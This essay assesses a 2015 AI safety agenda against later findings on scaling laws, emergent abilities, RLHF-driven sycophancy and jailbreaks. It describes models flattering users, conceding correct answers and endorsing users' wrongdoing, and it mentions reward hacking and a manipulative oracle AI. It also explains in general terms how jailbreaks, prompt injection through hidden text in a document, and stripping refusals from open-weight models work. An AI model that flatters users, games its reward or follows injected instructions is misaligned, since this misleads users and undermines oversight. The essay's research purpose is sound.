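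Developers soon moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio. It gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but companies also pay for computing power each time somebody uses a model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which reportedly learned from 15 trillion tokens, over ten times what the Chinchilla ratio suggests. With the corrected constants, that much text would lower the third part of the loss from 0.075 at the Chinchilla ratio to 0.032. This estimate is rough because the constants come from DeepMind's text and networks.

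Researchers are still working on the formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines the difficulty of estimating scaling laws and describes DeepMind's fitting method as widely used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining network size and the amount of training text. On one collection of training runs, the new and old formulas made similar errors when predicting far beyond the runs used to fit them, provided the researchers fitted them to the full set. With a restricted set, the new formula's error was about a sixth of the old one's. So even forecasts of average loss depend on which formula a company chooses and which small networks it trains first.

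### Abilities that smaller models did not have

Companies spend money to lower a model's loss because they expect the model to become more useful. Many scores do improve smoothly as loss falls, but some do not. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases where a series of models scored no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then scored much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition that has become standard. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

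| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on a set of exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Doing better on maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

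The last case misled GPT-3's developers. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The developers suspected that the model failed because it read text in one direction only, and they suggested a network that used the words on both sides. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a one-directional design like GPT-3's, mainly because it was larger.

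Some techniques also work only on models above a certain size. Google researchers fine-tuned models on many tasks written as instructions, to get them to follow instructions for new tasks. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the new tasks and much larger models better. A company that had tried the technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

Abilities can appear in smaller models than the table suggests. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance but the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. They suggest that better training data may be one reason. Other researchers soon taught much smaller models to follow instructions. Once an ability has been shown to be possible, engineers often find a way to get it from a smaller model. This makes it harder to contain a dangerous ability by watching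 only the biggest models.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

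| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

With each row, the chance of getting a token right rises by 15 percentage points and the average number of mistakes falls by the same amount, but the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of only 100 questions, the model in the top row would probably get none right, so a researcher would record the ability as absent.

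Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. If a question has two options and the probability a model gives the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its mark on that question goes from 0 to 1. Its Brier score, here the square of the probability it gives the wrong option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models beat chance. Many reported cases of emergence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and more than 92% of these cases used one of two measures, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark. LaMDA's apparent jumps on multiple-choice tasks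 disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. They also created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

If they are right, emergent abilities are easier to forecast than Wei and colleagues thought. A researcher who picks a smooth measure and tests models on enough questions might predict an ability several model sizes before it appears.

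### The replies

Jason Wei, who was lead author on the 2022 paper, answered some of these points in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He pointed out that people who ask a model for 15 + 23 want 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be of little use to them. A smooth measure would be valuable if it helped to predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also gave cases where the smooth measure itself has a kink, such as a task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. On other tasks, scores get worse over several model sizes before they suddenly improve, and he doubted that a new measure would smooth these out.

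Both sides can be right about an example like the ten-token answer. The network may improve steadily while its usefulness changes abruptly, because an answer with one wrong digit is often worth nothing. The effect is stronger on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Real models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so these figures are only a guide.

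The same arithmetic turns a small error in forecasting per-step accuracy into a large error in forecasting the score on the whole task, which is what people care about. Suppose a company expects its next model to get each step right 95% of the time and the true figure is 97%. On a ten-step task it would forecast a score of 60% and see 74%. On a 100-step task it would forecast 0.6% and see 4.8%, eight times as much.

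Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, connected the jumps more directly to scaling laws by comparing models at the same pretraining loss. These models performed about equally well on many tasks, even if one was small and trained on more text and the other was large and trained on less. This held only when the models shared an architecture and training corpus. On certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous measures, which is evidence against the idea that scoring explains all of the jumps.

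They proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a lower pretraining loss have it and models with a higher one do not. This explains some of the smaller models that surprised Wei and colleagues, since good training can give a small model a low loss. The definition also suggests a way to forecast abilities. A company can predict the loss of its next model, and if it knows that three-digit addition appears below a certain loss, it can predict whether the model will be able to do it. But the company can learn that threshold only from models that have crossed it, so the method is least useful for abilities that no model has yet.

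### Can anyone forecast an ability?

Developers have had some success predicting performance on tasks that earlier models could already partly do. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, it described one method. Its researchers first predicted how much probability the largest model would assign to the right answers on a set of science questions. They then used small models and older, stronger ones to estimate the corresponding test score. The forecast was only slightly too low. This partly answers Wei's doubt about smooth measures, although the second step relied on older models that were already good at such questions.

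Research published in 2025 did not settle whether the jumps are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models that appear at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. None of these measures has a pass mark, so the scoring cannot easily explain the result. However, a sudden change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a sudden ability to write software. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of a measure is only part of the question, because researchers also have to decide what counts as mastering a task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes emergent abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

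The evidence suggests that many reported jumps in capability come from strict marking and short tests. But enough other cases remain that a smooth curve for one task is a poor basis for predicting performance on another.

### A predictable average and unpredictable parts

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear abruptly, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. In the earlier example of late fees in a lease, learning to multiply lowered the loss by 0.0045, assuming one token in a thousand needed it. Training with ten times Chinchilla's computing power lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05, so multiplication would account for less than a tenth of the drop, and nobody could tell from the loss curve whether the model had learned it. A skill that matters for one token in a million, such as spotting a rare flaw in security software, would have no visible effect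 on the curve.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements." They compared improvement in a language model's loss to the growth of an economy, which does not show the particular inventions behind it.

Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, varied widely by subject. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using a similar amount of computing power. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. On the exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, over 7 points higher than Gopher. It scored 67% in conceptual physics, compared with Gopher's 49%, and 70% in anatomy, compared with 56%. But it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics (32%, compared with 37%) and econometrics (39%, compared with 43%). Some of this variation may be chance,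 because the tests in single subjects are short, but the difference in loss does not indicate which subjects would improve.

The average also hides dangerous abilities. Wei and colleagues suggest that risks could emerge in the same way as skills, and mention writing harmful content and unintended deception. Like multiplication, such an ability can appear without anyone aiming for it. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that emergence would mean larger models could gain dangerous abilities without warning.

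Their explanation offers some reassurance, but only about abilities that somebody has thought to measure. To draw a smooth curve, a researcher has to run a test with known right answers on several smaller models, and no such test exists for a danger that nobody has imagined. A company can therefore know what its next model will cost and roughly what its loss will be, but still have to examine the finished model to find out what the model can do.

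### Scaling after pretraining

Since 2024, developers have also scaled two things that neither formula includes. One is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and software. The other is the computing power a model uses while answering. OpenAI combined them in o1, released in September 2024, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more of either. On a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%.

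Repeated attempts help most when a computer can recognise a right answer, as it can with a formal proof. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. Someone who tested the model with a handful of attempts would conclude that it could not solve the problem, while a customer who paid for 500 would almost certainly get a solution. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gains are smaller.

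Inference compute complicates the definition of emergence, because the same model can lack an ability when given little compute and have it when given more, without any change to its parameters. More reinforcement learning can also bring out abilities that could not have been predicted from the model's pretraining loss. The 2025 survey of emergent abilities treats reasoning models separately and describes how reinforcement learning shifts them from carrying out procedures towards planning strategy. A forecast based only on model size and training text would have missed much of the progress since 2024.

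### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because several factors are now growing at once, some forecasters track ability over time instead of against model size. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so people can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

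A forecaster can plot the best scores against model release dates and extend the line to estimate how capable the best models will be in a year.

An index of this kind has the same weakness as the loss, because it also reduces many tasks to one number. A model that is strong on mathematics benchmarks and weak on software could have the same score as a model with the opposite strengths, and the two could still differ greatly in a particular job.

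The trend also has no settled cause. It combines spending on chips, better training methods, reinforcement learning and, increasingly, AI's help with AI research. A scaling law at least relates loss to things a developer controls, but the trend in scores can change if any of these causes speeds up or runs out.

### "Progressing steadily"

Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that there was "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily", and they credited data and processing power with part of the recent success. They also described a "virtuous cycle", in which small improvements become worth large sums of money and so attract more investment. This describes well what happened to language models after 2020. But Russell and colleagues did not ask how much improvement a given investment would buy, which is a question scaling laws answer, so the laws are absent from the agenda by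 the standard set out earlier.

The agenda discusses sudden gains in capability under the heading of an "intelligence explosion", which would supposedly happen when a system improves itself. Russell and colleagues quote a panel of AI researchers who were sceptical of the idea but wanted more work on it. GPT-3, however, learned to add three-digit numbers because its developers trained a larger network on the same kind of text. The agenda therefore misdescribes emergent capabilities by attributing abrupt progress to self-improvement, which played no part in the early cases.

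Russell and colleagues come closer to anticipating emergent capabilities when they suggest studying the "types of unexpected generalization" that would be most troublesome in very capable systems. But they then discuss how a system's concepts will carry over to new situations, not whether a larger system will have abilities that a smaller one lacked.

The companion survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, includes a chapter on forecasting. It covers how quickly hardware will improve, how the world's computing power is distributed, and how much warning people will have before general AI arrives. It also cites a finding that in six areas better algorithms had contributed nearly as much to progress as better hardware. One of its questions is which subfields of AI will "benefit particularly from hardware performance improvements". A researcher who took up that question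 might have plotted error against computing power in several subfields, and come close to what Kaplan and colleagues did five years later.

The survey treats hardware mainly as something that improves over the years for everyone. It does not consider that one company might use a thousand times more of it on a single model, or what that model could do. It comes closest in its section on self-improving AI, which calls for a way to model how much self-improvement different amounts of intelligence and computation could achieve. This would have been a formula relating computation to progress for a machine that rewrites itself, but ordinary networks trained on text soon turned out to follow such a formula.

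## Sycophancy and training on human approval

Even a network that predicts text well may continue a question with another question, or with a bad answer of a kind common online. To turn a predictor into an assistant, developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. This made language models far more useful, but it also seems to have made them more likely to agree with whoever is asking.

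### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. For example, if a user proudly shares a plan for a café, a sycophantic model might praise it even though the plan forecasts a profit of £20,000 a year but leaves out £30,000 of rent.

- Sycophancy: the model would point out the missing rent in a stranger's plan, but it praises this user's forecast.
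- Politeness: the model compliments the clear layout, then explains that the rent turns the profit into a loss of £10,000.
- Honest error: the model overlooks the rent, and would overlook it whoever had written the plan.
- Deliberate manipulation: a lender's system detects the missing rent and praises the plan anyway, in order to sell the user a loan.

Researchers usually distinguish sycophancy from other errors by asking a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion added. If the model gets only the second version wrong, the opinion probably caused the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes mistakes that a model makes even when the user has shown no opinion.

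Some sycophancy involves no factual claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions or self-image. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may want to hear that they didn't, so a model can be sycophantic by disagreeing with them.

### From comparisons to a reward

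The usual way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3:

1. Developers fine-tune the pretrained network on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark which ones they prefer.
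3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The raters never have to put a number on an answer. The reward model's scores only have to predict their choices, through this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

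Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95%.

The penalty in the last step is there because the reward model is an imperfect guide, especially to answers unlike those the raters compared. Without it, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well. Training therefore aims for the highest value of:

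average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The penalty weight β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset the penalty for a given change.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose two answers to a request are equally good except that one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices if the flattering answer scores higher by log(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41.

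The best possible result of the training has an exact formula. It appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). If the starting model gives an answer y the probability π₀(y), the optimal model gives it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when one divides the probability of the flattering answer by that of the plain one, which leaves:

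new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(0.405/β)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^4.05, or 57.7. This equals 1.5^10, where 1.5 is the raters' 60-to-40 odds. The table shows the effect on a starting model that flatters in 10% of its answers.

| Penalty weight β | Factor by which the odds of flattery rise | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
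| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 87% |

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer and 40% prefer a plain one. Pretraining rewards a network for matching how often things occur, so a network trained that way to predict the raters' choices would give flattery a probability of 60%. RLHF instead trains the model to maximise a reward based on those choices. If the penalty for departing from the original model is light, the model flatters far more than 60% of the time, and the raters who chose the plain answer have little influence on the result.

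Real training stops short of this optimum, and real answers differ in many ways besides flattery. It can also be hard to tell from the raters' votes whether training will increase or reduce flattery. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training this depends on the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. Suppose flattery wins 60 to 40 in nine pairs but loses 1 to 99 in a tenth, where it is grotesque. The log odds are 0.41 nine times and −4.60 once, for an average of about −0.09, so light training would slightly reduce flattery even though raters favoured it in nine of the ten pairs. Under strong training, a few flattering answers with very high scores can reverse the direction again.

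### The first measurements

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, warned in 2021 that training on human judgements could reward answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their multiple-choice tests, a user briefly described themselves, revealing a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a question on that subject. Models trained with RLHF tended to pick the answer that matched the user's view, and larger models generally did so more often.

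*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta mainly on answers written in ordinary prose, because few real users introduce themselves before asking a multiple-choice question. The assistants gave more positive feedback on the same poem, argument or mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

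In another test, the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Some deference is reasonable, because a doubtful user may know something the model does not, but that cannot justify apologising for nearly every correct answer. Deference is harder to defend in the test with poems, because all five assistants could identify who wrote the 15 famous poems used. When a user credited one to the wrong poet, they often wrote an analysis that repeated the mistake.

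Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label the answers in each pair for 23 features, such as being truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted 71% of the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though the raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but in the formula above even a preference of 56 to 44 multiplies the odds by 11 when the penalty weight is 0.1.

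Raters may also choose a sycophantic answer because it convinces them. Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive answers that agreed with 266 popular misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also chose the truthful answer less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so wanting their own opinions confirmed cannot fully explain their choices.

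RLHF does not fully explain sycophancy. Two kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage. Pretraining may contribute, since people online often reply to those who share their opinions, and a model that predicts this text well learns to write similar replies. Using Claude 2's reward model to select the best of many answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy, although it worked less well than using the same reward model with an added request for truthful answers.

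### How strongly raters favour agreement

Researchers at Meta have since disputed the idea that human raters generally reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the winning and losing answers were in three datasets in which people compared answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF came from crowd workers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from people in five countries. The last two columns below exclude pairs whose answers were equally agreeable and use the earlier formula with a penalty weight of 0.1.

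| Collection | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable | Share without ties | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% | 35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% | 37 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% | 2.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, and add that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, as when the user has a fact right. Its weakness is less reassuring than it sounds, because a preference of 59 to 41 is close to the one in the worked example. The point about where it is largest matters more. A reward model that favoured agreement only with users who are right would do no harm, but most reward models have no independent way to check the facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that comparisons full of valid claims could teach a reward model to reward agreement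 more generally.

Whether raters prefer agreeable answers depends heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and lost by 2 in Community Alignment.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing replies did on 30–40% of them. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic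 on the rest. This supports their account of the mechanism.

One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the amplification of sycophancy. The method requires a program that can reliably recognise such agreement, and a model trained against a faulty one might learn forms of agreement that the program misses.

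Shapira and colleagues also argue that their results support replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can reintroduce sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained copies of a small Llama model on each rule and on its opposite. The copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites, and the rate was higher for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results, so the experiment demonstrates a possible cause but doesn't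 measure how common it is.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

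OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. This is the company's own early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the button-based reward.

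OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

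### What flattery does to users

The trouble with approval as a measure is clearest in experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The human advice came from popular Reddit replies and newspaper columnists, so the comparison probably reflects American norms.

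Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that took the forum's side. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers made the model sycophantic for some participants and not for others. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

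| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so the effect does not seem limited to unusually vulnerable people. One reason may be that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

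The evidence that sycophancy harms judgement is stronger than the evidence that it creates dependence. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to models, so the flattery very likely caused the difference in what people believed about their own conduct. But they asked about intentions right after a single session, and did not observe whether participants later apologised or came to rely on the model over months. The quality ratings are still a problem for RLHF, because participants gave higher ratings to the model that served them worse, and developers train on ratings of this kind.

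### How current models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The rate at which models agreed when they should have objected ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have since released newer ones. This range suggests that a developer can train on human feedback and still keep sycophancy very low, at least on a test like this.

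The models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to who the user was. The users were invented and the messages were meant to be difficult, so these figures do not show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. They do suggest that assistants which remember their users need separate testing.

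### Manipulated rewards and the flattering answer

The 2015 agenda comes closest to discussing sycophancy in its long-term section on validity. Russell and colleagues expect that when reinforcement learning systems become "very capable and general", an effect like Goodhart's law will appear, "in which sophisticated agents attempt to manipulate or directly control their reward signals". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, a school judged only on exam results may stop teaching anything not in the exam. The agents that Russell and colleagues describe might deceive the person who assigns their reward, or take over the computer that records it.

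*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes a superintelligent "Oracle AI" that might slant its answers to get experiments done. This AI seems even closer to a language model, because it only answers questions. The survey also includes the question of how to train AI researchers to resist manipulation by an AI they are trying to contain.

Both passages concern a very capable system with an aim of its own, but sycophancy requires neither great capability nor an independent aim. The Llama model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained has only 3 billion parameters and is not a sophisticated agent. It became more agreeable because training strengthened whatever had earned a higher score. The survey's oracle also changes its answers to steer the user toward its own purpose, whereas a sycophantic model changes them to suit what the user already thinks. A researcher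 who studied the oracle in 2015 would have worked on detecting hidden goals and resisting persuasion, and would have had little reason to check whether ordinary raters preferred agreeable answers.

A defender of the agenda can reply that sycophancy is an example of Goodhart's law. Approval was a fairly good sign of a helpful answer until developers trained models to win it, and the GPT-4o update is almost a textbook case. The agenda's example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again also shows that a badly chosen measure can make even a simple machine misbehave. Anyone who put the two passages together would have understood the general problem.

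This defence holds for the agenda's principle but not for its forecast. Russell and colleagues tied the effect to very capable systems and to attempts at manipulation, so a reader would have expected it late and would not have looked for it in assistants that could not reliably stick to a correct answer, which is where it appeared. The vacuum cleaner's fault is also easier to repair, because its designer can read the requirement and replace it with one about the cleanliness of the floor. An RLHF reward comes from many thousands of human choices, and advice about a quarrel has no comparable outcome to measure instead. By the standard set out earlier, the agenda misdescribes sycophancy because it applies the right principle to the wrong kind of system. Its description better fits later cases of reward hacking by language model agents.

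Russell and colleagues deserve more credit for their proposed remedy. Right after warning about rewards, they recommend research on systems that learn values. They mention inverse reinforcement learning, then approaches that make other assumptions about the person "whose preferences are being learned". They cite a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on inferring what someone values from comparisons between pairs of options, which the survey calls preference learning. A reward model does the same on a much larger scale. Paul Christiano, who received one of the institute's 2015 grants, was the lead author of the 2017 paper on which RLHF builds.

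The agenda therefore pointed towards the method that made language models useful as assistants, and presented it as a way around the problem with rewards. But developers used the learned preferences as a reward, and the problem returned in a milder form. The phrase about assumptions could have led a researcher to this problem, since one could assume that people sometimes choose a pleasing answer over one that serves them better, but Russell and colleagues did not explore that possibility.

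## Jailbreaks and the agenda's idea of security

Developers also use RLHF to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A reader might expect to find this problem under the agenda's "Security" heading.

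### What security meant in 2015

Russell and colleagues define security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". Their first examples are Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two flaws found in widely used software in 2014. Heartbleed was in a program that encrypts web traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords. Programmers fixed the flaw by adding the missing check.

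The agenda recommends hardware and software designed to rule out many flaws of this type. It also recommends using AI to detect intrusions, analyse malware and search programs for exploitable errors, and it predicts that attackers would use AI too. This was a good forecast of AI's effect on computer security.

A jailbreak has little in common with Heartbleed. The user has an account and permission to type anything, and the software runs as its programmers wrote it. The weakness is in what the network learned, which is spread over billions of parameters, so programmers cannot fix it by adding a missing check or by proving that the program has no memory errors.

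The agenda's definition of security is broad enough to cover jailbreaks, since a jailbreak can be read as "intentional manipulation" by someone who has permission to use a chatbot but not to get weapons advice from it. But a researcher who took up the short-term examples would have studied memory safety or malware, not how a model responds to different wordings. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* does consider how an AI might manipulate a person through conversation, which is the reverse of a jailbreak.

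### Jailbreaks and similar attacks

| Attack | What the attacker does | What fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that the model answers instead of refusing | Learned behaviour | More training, or filters around the model |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model reads for somebody else | Learned behaviour | The same, plus limits on what the model can do |
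| Software exploit | Sends input that triggers an error in a program | Code | A corrected program |
| Retraining an open-weight model | Downloads the parameters and trains the refusals away | Nothing, since the attacker controls the model | None for copies already downloaded |

The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection. For example, an employer might ask a model to summarise a job application that contains hidden text telling the model to recommend the candidate. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives the employer's request and the application as one sequence of tokens, and can tell them apart only by what it learned in training.

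The agenda comes closer to anticipating prompt injection than jailbreaks. It notes that AI systems connected in networks "will have to intelligently manage their trust", and suggests research on the reputations of the parties they deal with. Reputation is only a partial answer, because a document from a trusted colleague can contain hidden instructions.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to protect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's refusals. Users can also switch off any filters, and the developer can't patch copies on other people's computers. A summary of a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

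### Why refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these goals can conflict. A jailbreak can be written so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text.

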